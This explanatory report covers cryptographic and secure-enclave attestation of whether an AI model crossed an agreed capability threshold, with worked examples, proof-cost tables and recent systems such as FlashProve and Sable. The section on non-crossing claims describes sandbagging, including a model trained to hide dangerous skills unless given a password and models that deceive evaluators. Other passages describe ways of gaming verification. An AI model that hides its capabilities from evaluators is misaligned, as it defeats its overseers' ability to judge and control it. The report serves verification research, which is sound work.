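# Cryptographic and secure-enclave attestation that an AI model crossed a capability threshold

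## What a threshold attestation has to show

A threshold attestation is checkable evidence that a particular AI model met, or did not meet, an agreed score on an agreed evaluation. States would want such evidence if they had agreed to halt or restrict training once a model reached a stated level of capability. If one party announced that a model had reached that level, another would have reason to doubt it, because a halt is expensive and even a false alarm would stop a rival's work. Testing the model directly might settle the dispute, but the model's owner will not hand it over and the doubter will not hand over its tests. Researchers have proposed two techniques to address this. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation on hidden data produced the stated result. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor, whose hardware can sign a record of the software running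 inside it.

No agreement of this kind exists. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* noted in November 2026. There are many proposals, however. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) outlines a treaty under which large models undergo audits, and states pause the development of any model that their AI safety institutes find unacceptably risky. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI developer OpenAI, called for limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation that includes mandatory safety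 thresholds, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Between states the difficulty is proof, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists verifying another country's claims about its AI systems among the open technical problems.

### What each side keeps secret

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the usual reasons for guarding them. These are the cost of training, which the paper puts at tens of millions of dollars for the leading commercial models of the time, and the risk that stolen weights would be misused or harm national security. The case for guarding them is even stronger under an agreement to restrain powerful models,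 because giving the weights to a skeptical rival would spread the capability that the agreement restricts.

Test items need to be kept secret for two reasons. If they leak into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill, a problem known as contamination. Bucknall and colleagues mention that testers of OpenAI's o3 guarded against this by using a "semi-private" set of puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark and holding back the fully private set, because the model could be reached only through servers that OpenAI controlled. Test items can also be dangerous to release. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of a model's insight into biological weapons may itself contain knowledge about such weapons.

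Detailed results are sensitive too. A transcript of a model breaking into a computer shows others how to do it, and a list of solved and failed tasks reveals what the model can and cannot do. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how a tester could exploit this by including hidden items that check whether a state's model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, which could expose a weakness in that state's military. A model's owner therefore has reason to distrust a test it cannot read. The attestation that reveals the least would convey a single bit of information, "at or above the threshold" or "below it".

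Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict in set notation. *P*<sub>M</sub> is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>E</sub> is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Likewise, *P*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>M</sub> is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. A dispute over a threshold fits this definition well because the evaluator needs assurance about a model it may not see, and the owner needs assurance about a test it may not see.

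### The basic concepts

An **evaluation run** is one execution of a model on a set of test items. The software around the model, called the harness, presents each item with instructions, gives the model tools such as a command line, and limits time or text. The model produces its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness controlled by its sampling settings. A grader marks each answer, and the marks add up to a score. The same weights can score quite differently in a different harness. Suppose two states agree on a hidden suite of 100 cyber tasks, each of which requires the model to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string. They set the threshold at 50 tasks solved, and one state's model solves 62.

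A **hash** function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing one digit of the input produces a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The hash of a file of weights therefore works as its fingerprint. To make a **commitment**, the owner of some data *m* picks a long random number *r*, joins the two, and publishes their hash, *c* = *H*(*m* ‖ *r*). Outsiders cannot check guesses about *m* against *c* because they do not know *r*. If the owner later reveals *m* and *r*, anyone can recompute *c* and confirm that the data are unchanged. In the invented case, the state with the model commits to its weights and the testing state commits to its 100 tasks before either learns anything about the other's data.

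A signer computes a **digital signature** from a message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, and changing the message invalidates the existing one. A signature proves who made a claim but not that the claim is true, so a state could validly sign "our model solved 62 of 100" even if the model had solved fewer.

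A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. A prover who saw no difference would have to guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly in all 20 rounds. Correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ without telling her which ball is red. Cryptographers likewise require zero-knowledge proofs about computer programs to reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement and to be sound, meaning that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability.

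To prove something about an evaluation run, the prover rewrites the whole computation as a very large system of equations. The verifier then checks that system at random points, where a false computation fails almost surely. In the invented case, the prover would show that there are weights matching one commitment, and tasks matching another, for which the agreed program counts at least 50 solved. Harack and colleagues note that with some proofs of this type, the verifier needs to trust only its own computer and the method of checking, and can know nothing about the machine that produced the proof, an advantage no hardware can match. The basic form of the technique hides the prover's data from the verifier but does not hide the verifier's data from the prover, so the party running the model has to see the tasks even if the test is meant to be hidden. The testing state can release them after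 the other side has committed to its weights, but it can hardly use them again.

A **secure enclave**, also called a trusted execution environment, can in principle conceal both sides' data. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes it as an isolated environment that encrypts data before they enter memory and decrypts them only for computation, so the data stay protected even if an attacker controls the operating system. One state would load encrypted weights, the other would load encrypted tasks, and only the agreed result would come out. Harack observes that the designers of enclaves did not have great powers in mind as attackers, and thinks it unwise to bet against the United States or China if either seriously tried to break in. The RAND page also repeats a vendor's advertising claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

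**Remote attestation** lets a distant party check what software an enclave is running. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for it. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software inside and signs that hash with the key. The distant party checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with that of a program both sides have inspected. If everything matches, it sends its secrets in encrypted form. The key and the certificate, on which this process depends, are together called the root of trust. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. RAND also uses the word "attestation" more loosely, for assurances about an AI model's performance or fairness. A hardware report identifies a program, and any score in it was written by that program, so the report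 itself gives no such assurance.

### Four links between a score and a claim

"This model has crossed the threshold" is a short sentence that bundles several assertions. In the invented case it holds only if all of these do:

- **Right model:** the weights that produced the score are the weights the claim is about.
- **Right test:** the tasks, the harness and the grading are those the states agreed on.
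- **Faithful run:** the model really ran on those tasks, under those conditions, and the count of 62 is correct.
- **Meaning:** solving 50 of the 100 tasks amounts to the capability that the states set out to restrict.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide the problem similarly. They want an evaluation to test the correct model, protect both sides' secrets, and measure what it should. They judge that the technical side of secure external evaluation is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, although existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state. The science of evaluation, in their view, still needs substantial progress. Going through the links in turn shows which depend on mathematics, which on hardware and which on judgement.

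Both techniques are designed to show that a computation was carried out faithfully. A sound proof rules out a miscounted or made-up score, and an intact enclave does the same for anyone who trusts the chip. Neither shows that the attested run was the only one. Suppose a model has an independent 45 per cent chance of passing each of the 100 tasks. Its expected score is 45, but about 18 runs in 100 will reach the threshold of 50 by luck. A prover who can run the suite ten times and submit the best result therefore has a roughly 87 per cent chance of obtaining a valid attestation that the model crossed the threshold. The states can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and by jointly drawing the random seed, which determines the model's sampling, after the owner has committed to the weights.

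An attestation could show that the model in service is the same one that was tested. Scher and Thiergart propose hashing the model's code and weights and signing the hash with a chip's private key, both at testing and at deployment, so that an inspector can compare the two hashes. This addresses a concern raised by Bucknall and colleagues that developers have a commercial incentive to test one version and give customers another. It does not address undeclared models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a demonstration by Pistillo and Villalobos of how a developer could get around a limit on training compute by training a "teacher" model above the limit, never deploying it, and using its outputs to train a marketable model below the limit. The same method could be used to get around a capability threshold, since the smaller model's attestation would be valid while the teacher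 remained in storage, undeclared.

Commitments also fix the test, so the testing state cannot replace tasks after seeing how the model does, and a hash of the harness shows that both sides used the same code. They do not show that the hidden tasks match the agreement's description. A state that wanted to deny a crossing could fill its suite with unsolvable tasks. A partial remedy is to commit to 120 tasks, open 20 chosen at random for inspection, and run the remaining 100. If 12 of the 120 were defective, the inspection would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. The 20 inspected tasks would no longer be secret, and if the tasks were hazardous, both sides would have to trust the inspectors with them. Harack and colleagues suggest neutral states or institutions for such a role but leave open the general problem of checking hidden tests.

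Neither a cryptographic proof nor a secure enclave can establish that 50 tasks is the right threshold, or that the practice systems resemble real ones. The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks give little help because they are largely qualitative, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Someone has to turn a phrase such as "can carry out serious attacks without human help" into a test suite and a passing score, and the states have to accept both. The model's score is also subject to sampling error. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a wider range of cyber work, a score of 62 has a standard error of about 5 tasks, so it is about two and a half standard errors above the threshold, while a score of 53 would be too close to the threshold to show that the model had crossed it.

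A test that is easier to verify can be a less accurate measure of risk. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds this trade-off in the conditions under which states might relax limits on AI. Conditions that are unambiguous to check tend to be less accurate about the underlying risk. The same should apply to conditions that trigger a halt. One example is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For *N* pieces *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>N</sub>, it is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)), where *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for industry-wide limits (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The calculation needs no tools, grader or sampling,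 so it would be far simpler to prove than 100 attempted break-ins, but perplexity is a very indirect measure of any particular dangerous ability.

### Who makes the claim, and why

A *crossing claim* is that a model reached the threshold, and a *non-crossing claim* is that it stayed below. The prover makes the claim and supplies the evidence, and the verifier checks the claim. The links that deserve suspicion depend on what the prover stands to gain.

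A developer or state may claim that its own model has crossed the threshold because it wants others to stop too. Anews reports that OpenAI, which paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. The claimant may also want the standing that comes with a powerful model or, if it trails in other respects, a halt that binds a leading rival. OpenAI has already made such a claim without attestation, declaring in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability on the company's own scale. Harack and colleagues consider such claims easy to prove, because a state can demonstrate the capability. Attestation is for a state that would rather not do so in public, for instance with a live cyberattack. A dishonest prover here wants a score that is too high, so the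 verifier should look for leaked tasks, hints in the harness, or human experts secretly helping. Low effort in testing doesn't undermine the claim, because a model that honestly solved 62 tasks can solve at least that many.

A state has more obvious motives for claiming that its model has *not* crossed the threshold than for claiming that it has. It may want to continue training, or to reassure rivals who might otherwise race ahead or strike first. The non-crossing claim is also logically harder to prove. *S*(*M*, *h*) is the score of model *M* under testing conditions *h*, which include a harness, a set of tools and perhaps some further training. A crossing claim requires only one set of conditions with *S*(*M*, *h*) ≥ 50, while a non-crossing claim requires *S*(*M*, *h*) < 50 for every set of conditions that anyone might later devise, and for every model that the state possesses.

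Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, and a prover who wants a low score has no incentive to do it well. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. Harack and colleagues describe a model trained to hide its dangerous skills unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, such a model might solve 30 of the 100 tasks, and a zero-knowledge proof of that run would still be correct. A model might also hold back without its developer's knowledge. Chinese official guidance on AI safety now names models that deceive their evaluators as a risk, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Scher and Thiergart list proof of sufficient elicitation among the mechanisms that verification would need, but say such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. An attested low score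 is therefore much weaker evidence of what a model can do than an attested high one, however good the cryptography.

A third kind of claimant is a state that accuses a rival of having crossed the threshold. It does not hold the rival's weights, so it cannot use either technique without the rival's cooperation. A zero-knowledge proof has to start from the hidden data, and an enclave can run only what somebody loads into it. Scher and Thiergart write that trusted external evaluation almost certainly needs the developer's participation, though not its honesty. If the rival offers the model to the public, the accuser can send it the tasks and grade the answers, but this shows the rival the test. Otherwise the accuser has to rely on intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart think that the economic or military use of a far stronger model might be visible from outside, but that its use in cyber operations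 or AI research might not be. An accuser that stole the weights could produce a valid proof about them, but would still have to show where they came from. An agreement can oblige each state to submit its models to evaluation on request, so that a refusal itself counts as grounds for suspicion.

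## Zero-knowledge proofs of benchmark scores: the 2024 demonstration

South and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a general system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify a model's test scores. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that requires no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. South and colleagues were concerned that when a company publishes a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test items) for a model outsiders cannot inspect, its customers have to take the score on trust. The system produces what the paper calls a verifiable evaluation attestation, a package of proofs that a model with fixed, secret weights reached a stated score on public test items.

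The idea predates the 2024 demonstration. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *zkCNN*, proved single predictions and overall accuracy for image-recognition networks. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, described how a buyer could verify the accuracy of a hidden model before paying for it. South and colleagues added a system that accepts almost any neural network, and described how a developer would assemble, publish and later rely on an attestation.

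### From weights to an attested score

The prover first fixes the model's weights. Each proof in the package includes a calculation of their hash, which is public and the same in every proof, so the prover cannot use one model for the easy items and another for the hard ones.

Next, the prover runs a toolkit called ezkl, which automatically turns the model into an arithmetic circuit, a long list of equations between whole numbers. To express the product of two lists of numbers, *x* and *y*, ezkl introduces running totals *m* and requires *m*<sub>i+1</sub> = *m*<sub>i</sub> + *x*<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>i</sub> at every step. Only the values an honest calculation would produce satisfy all the equations. South and colleagues reduce every operation in a network to running sums, running products like this one, item-by-item arithmetic and table lookups.

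Neural networks normally calculate with fractions of varying precision, which are very inefficient to express as equations. The toolkit therefore produces an *integer version* of the model, which uses only whole-number arithmetic. Its outputs can differ from the original's by a few per cent. The attested score belongs to the integer version, so two states would have to agree to use that score, though the prover can calculate it before generating any proofs.

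Building the circuit also yields a large proving key and a small verification key. Both depend on public parameters that someone has to generate from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could undermine the proofs. The usual remedy is a ceremony with many contributors, which is secure if at least one of them destroys their share. Rival states could each contribute, so each would need to trust only itself.

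The prover runs the model on the test items as usual, records each input and output, and generates a proof for each pair. To produce a score, the prover can publish all the proofs, so that anyone can check them, compare the outputs with the answer key and count the correct answers. Alternatively, it can generate a further proof about the individual proofs, which reveals the total but not the separate outputs.

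An attestation would be worth little if the company then served its customers a different model. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge it, and the company must then prove that weights with the published hash produce that answer from that input. Because proofs are slow, the company answers first and proves later. South and colleagues concede that this weakens the guarantee slightly, because the proof shows that the company holds a model which gives the answer, but not that this model gave it at the time. Random challenges make up for much of this weakness. Kang and colleagues' figures imply that if 72 randomly chosen answers all pass, the customer can be 95 per cent confident that the company altered no more than 5 per cent of its answers. But outsiders can challenge only answers they have seen, so other states cannot use this method to check a model that a state uses only inside its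 own laboratories or armed forces.

### What the proofs cost

South and colleagues measured the resources needed to prove a single inference (one pass of an input through the model) for eight models. The largest was an image generator with about a million parameters, and the slowest to prove was nanoGPT, a tiny language model. The datasets were also modest, such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

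| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 23 KB | 16 MB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 KB | 276 MB |
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small image-recognition network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
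| Sequence model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (VAE decoder) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters. NanoGPT has a quarter of the image generator's parameters but performs about four times as many operations, and its proof took twenty times as long. Memory was the tightest limit because the proving key has to fit in it. The original experiments used a machine with a terabyte of memory and no graphics processor.

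At 46 minutes per proof, a test of 100 questions with one-word answers would take nanoGPT's owner more than three days. Longer answers would take much more time to prove, because the model produces them one token (a piece of text) at a time. If each of the 100 cyber tasks in the invented case took 1,000 tokens and each token needed its own proof, one machine would need almost nine years, and nanoGPT could not solve such tasks anyway. Proving has since become much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token input to models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, although these figures are sums of separate timings of the main operations on a graphics processor, not measurements of a complete proof.

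NanoGPT's inference takes about 51 million operations, which a processor core doing a billion per second would finish in a twentieth of a second. Verifying the proof took more than fifty times as long. For a model this small, the proof saves the verifier no work, and its only benefit is keeping the weights secret. Proofs do save work for larger models, because verification time grows much more slowly than inference time. Liang and colleagues report verification times below half a second for models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

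### Why checking can take less work than computing

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to check the product of two matrices without repeating the multiplication. The image-recognition scheme *ValidCNN* builds on this idea.

Take arithmetic modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 counts. Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (2, 1) and (5, 3). Their product has rows (12, 7) and (26, 15), which reduce to (5, 0) and (5, 1). Suppose a prover claims instead that the product is a matrix *C* with rows (5, 0) and (5, 2). The verifier picks a random vector *r*, say (3, 4), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*:

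- *Br* = (10, 27), which reduces to (3, 6), and so *A*(*Br*) = (15, 33), which reduces to (1, 5).
- *Cr* = (15, 23), which reduces to (1, 2).

The results differ, so the claim is false. The check misses this error only when the second entry of *r* is 0, because that entry multiplies the error. This happens for 7 of the 49 possible vectors, or one in seven, and no wrong product passes more often. With ten independent vectors, the chance of missing the error falls to 1 in 7<sup>10</sup>, about one in 280 million. Real proof systems work modulo a prime of about 255 binary digits, where a single random choice is enough.

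For matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product itself. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, however, it takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. The prover has to fix *C* before learning *r*, or it could choose an error that the check would miss.

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to see the matrices, but here one of them holds secret weights. The sumcheck protocol avoids this by reducing a claim about a whole matrix to a claim about a few single values. It numbers the rows of *A* 0 and 1 and extends them linearly, so that row *u* is (1 − *u*) times row 0 plus *u* times row 1. "Row 2" of *A* is then (5, 6), and "column 5" of *B*, defined the same way, is (4, 2). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives 5·4 + 6·2 = 32, or 4 modulo 7. The entry at row 2, column 5 of the product, extended by the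 same rule, should also be 4. The true product passes this check, but the prover's false one gives 0 and fails.

With large matrices, that sum has thousands of terms, and sumcheck shortens it too. In the example, the terms are the values of *g*(*X*) = (5 + *X*)(4 − 2*X*) at *X* = 0 and *X* = 1. The prover sends *g*, and the verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) equals the claimed total. The verifier then picks a random *X*, say 3, and only has to confirm *g*(3), which depends on one value from each matrix. A prover who claims a false total has to send a different quadratic, which can match the true one at no more than two of the seven possible points. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds.

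To cover a whole network, the verifier starts from the output and works backwards. At each layer, sumcheck replaces a claim about one value of the layer's output with claims about one value of its input and one value of its weights. The claim about the input becomes the claim about the previous layer's output, and the process repeats until it reaches the test items. If these are public, the verifier checks the last claim itself. The prover settles the claims about weights with a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove a single value derived from a committed table and keep the rest hidden. For the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues calculate that a false step has a chance below 2<sup>−209</sup> of passing all the random checks. The commitments are weaker and raise the estimate for the whole proof to about 2<sup>−127</sup>. South and colleagues' system arranges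 its equations in a large grid instead of using sumcheck, but it also relies on the fact that different polynomials rarely agree at a random point.

Some steps in a network are neither sums nor products. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero, and another uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. For these, both systems use tables of permitted inputs and outputs. If a step could receive only the whole numbers from −2 to 2, the table for replacing negatives would hold five pairs: (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The prover then shows that every pair in its computation appears in the table. It merges each pair into one number with a random multiplier and proves, for a random β, that

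Σ<sub>i</sub> 1/(β + *s*<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>j</sub> *m*<sub>j</sub>/(β + *t*<sub>j</sub>),

where the *s*<sub>i</sub> are the pairs in the computation, the *t*<sub>j</sub> are the entries of the table, and *m*<sub>j</sub> is the number of times the computation uses entry *j*. A forged pair contributes a term on the left that nothing on the right can match, except by a very rare coincidence. In Liang and colleagues' system one such argument covers about eight million pairs with a table of 4,096 entries. The verifier builds the table itself, because a prover who could choose the table could change the function.

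### The statement to be proved

A threshold attestation needs a more demanding statement than "this model scored 62 on this public test". With the commitments introduced earlier, it reads:

There exist *W*, *r*<sub>W</sub>, *D* and *r*<sub>D</sub> such that *c*<sub>W</sub> = *H*(*W* ‖ *r*<sub>W</sub>), *c*<sub>D</sub> = *H*(*D* ‖ *r*<sub>D</sub>), and Σ<sub>i=1…N</sub> *G*(*d*<sub>i</sub>, *F*(*W*, *d*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>i</sub>)) ≥ *T*.

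- *W* is the model's weights, and *c*<sub>W</sub> is the commitment that its owner published before seeing the test.
- *D* is the list of items *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>N</sub>, and *c*<sub>D</sub> is the testing state's commitment to them. In the invented case *N* is 100, and each item contains a practice system and its secret string.
- *r*<sub>W</sub> and *r*<sub>D</sub> are the random numbers used in the two commitments, and *H* is the hash function.
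- *F* is the agreed program that runs the model on an item, including the harness, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the random seed for the model's sampling on that item.
- *G* is the grader. It returns 1 if the model's answer contains the secret string and 0 if it does not.
- *T* is the threshold, here 50.

The commitments, the programs *F* and *G*, the seeds, *N*, and *T* are public. The model solved 62 tasks, so the statement is true. A verifier who checks the proof learns only that the model solved at least 50.

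Proving that suitable weights exist is not quite enough. Because a hash is so short, a great many files must share it, even though nobody can find two that do. Weights that match *c*<sub>W</sub> and solve all 100 tasks may therefore well exist even if the prover doesn't have them. For this reason, cryptographers require knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who passes the check must actually possess the data. Even so, *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that a verifier accepts any weights that open the commitment and produce the output, whether or not they belong to the model that people have in mind.

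Parts of the statement already appear in the literature. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a circuit with hidden weights, a public test set and a performance threshold. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) comes closer to the secrecy the statement requires, because its prover commits to both a model and a set of reference data. The protocol compares a measure of the model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy) with a public limit.

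### Hidden items, a hidden score and an automatic grader

The 2024 attestations cover public test items, and South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on those items and little else. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) tailored training data to a known test and obtained models that a sound proof would certify as more than 99 per cent accurate but that were less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh items of the same kind. They judged six of nine earlier certification schemes at least partly vulnerable. To prevent this, they propose that the developer commit to the model before the auditor draws the items, and prove the score afterwards.

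Fresh items do not remove sampling error. Luck and colleagues bound the probability that the measured accuracy on *n* items is off by more than δ at 2*e*<sup>−2*n*δ²</sup>. With 10,000 items, the probability of an error of more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. With the 100 tasks of the invented case, the margin of error at the same confidence is more than 19 points. The bound is cautious, but by that standard a proof of "at least 50" shows only that the model would solve at least about 30 per cent of such tasks in general.

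The prover can keep the test items secret with a small technical change, by adding their hash to the circuit and no longer publishing them. Kang and colleagues had already proved inferences with both the weights and the inputs hidden. In their protocol for checking accuracy, the buyer commits to the test items and the seller commits to the model before the buyer sends the items. The seller may then look at the items and withdraw, so states using such a protocol would have to agree on what a withdrawal means. The prover still sees the items in such a scheme. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *pvCNN*, addressed this problem for image-recognition networks by combining zero-knowledge proofs with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data.

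Hiding the test also makes the score harder to interpret. South and colleagues call scores on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum" and suggest separate proofs of facts about the items, tied to the same hash. Such proofs could show that the 100 tasks are all different, but it is hard to see how they could show that the tasks are difficult, because a circuit can only calculate what someone has written as a formula.

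Hiding the score is the easiest of the three changes. South and colleagues can already conceal individual outputs and publish the total. To conceal the total as well, the circuit subtracts the threshold from it and checks that the difference is in a table of the integers from 0 to 50. With a threshold of 50, a score of 62 gives 12, which is in the table, but a score of 45 gives −5, which becomes *p* − 5 in arithmetic modulo a large prime *p* and is far outside the table's range.

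The grader is harder to prove, and how much harder depends on the test. For multiple-choice questions, it only has to compare one token with the answer key. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes software that calculates, inside a proof, standard measures of overlap between a model's text and a reference text, so the verifier never sees the model's output. Perplexity avoids the problem, and Liang and colleagues can prove the quantity behind it directly. For tests that ask a model to write a program, South and colleagues note that the proof would have to cover every token in the right order and then the program's execution.

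In the hypothetical case, the grader is simple to prove because it only checks for a secret string. The practice systems are harder. A model that breaks into a computer sends commands and reads the replies, and if the proof does not cover those replies, a dishonest prover can invent a system that hands over the string on request. To cover them, the prover must prove the operation of an entire simulated computer as well as the model. Alternatively, the testing state could run the practice systems itself and sign each reply, so that the proof would need to check only the signatures. This would take much less computation, but the testing state would see every command the model sent and so learn how a rival's model carries out an attack.

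## FlashProve and Sable: what it costs to prove a large evaluation run

Researchers have generally considered zero-knowledge proofs too slow for large language models. As recently as March, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) called the overhead prohibitive, at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Two systems released since then are reason to revise that estimate. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor (GPU).

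### Proving time in a common unit

A language model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it processes, so dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives a rate that can be compared across models. Picoseconds (ps), or trillionths of a second, are a convenient unit for this rate.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each token. A router sends the token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, and the parameters the token passes through are called active. Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model Anthropic tested FlashProve on, has 400.7 billion parameters, of which 16.15 billion are active.

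The oldest system in the comparison is zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024. It took 803 seconds to prove the processing of 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. That is 803 / (13 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2,048) seconds, or 30.2 ps per parameter and token. Solberg calculated the same rate for the newer systems:

| System | Model | Active parameters | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Rate |
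|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 13.0 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 ps |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 ps |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 ps |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 0.48 ps |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 0.75 ps |
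| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 ps |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 182 s | 3.36 ps |

On Qwen2.5-32B, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM. Some of that speedup comes from hardware, since Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and a higher clock speed. The systems also prove different things, and only zkLLM hides the weights.

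The last two rows show that the method alone does not determine the rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses about a tenth of its weights for each token, but Sable still has to commit to all 30.5 billion weights, and using fewer experts does not reduce the work on attention (the step in which each token draws on the earlier ones). FlashProve avoids most of this overhead on a much larger mixture of experts, though with far shorter texts.

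Several other results don't fit neatly into the table. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary 16-core processor, but Solberg could not convert the figure because the paper does not state the number of tokens. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which describes Anthropic's technical report, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on Llama 4 Maverick. That is about 3,200 ps, a hundred times slower than zkLLM. Infobae adds that the company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. Attestable labels its own benchmarks alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

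### Where the speed came from

The newer systems changed the kind of numbers they calculate with, how they commit to data, and how they use the GPU. The sumcheck protocol and lookup tables, explained in the previous section, are not the main reason for the gain, because zkLLM already used both.

zkLLM works modulo a prime of about 255 binary digits. A GPU handles 32 digits at a time, so it stores each such number in eight pieces, and multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes 64 smaller multiplications. Sable works modulo 2<sup>31</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1, about 2.1 billion, and each number fits in one piece. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime.

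Small primes create a risk of wraparound. Modulo 7, 3 × 4 equals 5, so a prover could write 5 where the true answer is 12 and still satisfy the equation. Sable prevents this by proving that every intermediate value is too small to wrap. The longest sums in its ordinary layers have 32,768 terms, each the product of two whole numbers no larger than 127, so they cannot exceed 529 million. Solberg had to find such a bound for every step of the model, and limited the precision of several steps to stay within their bounds.

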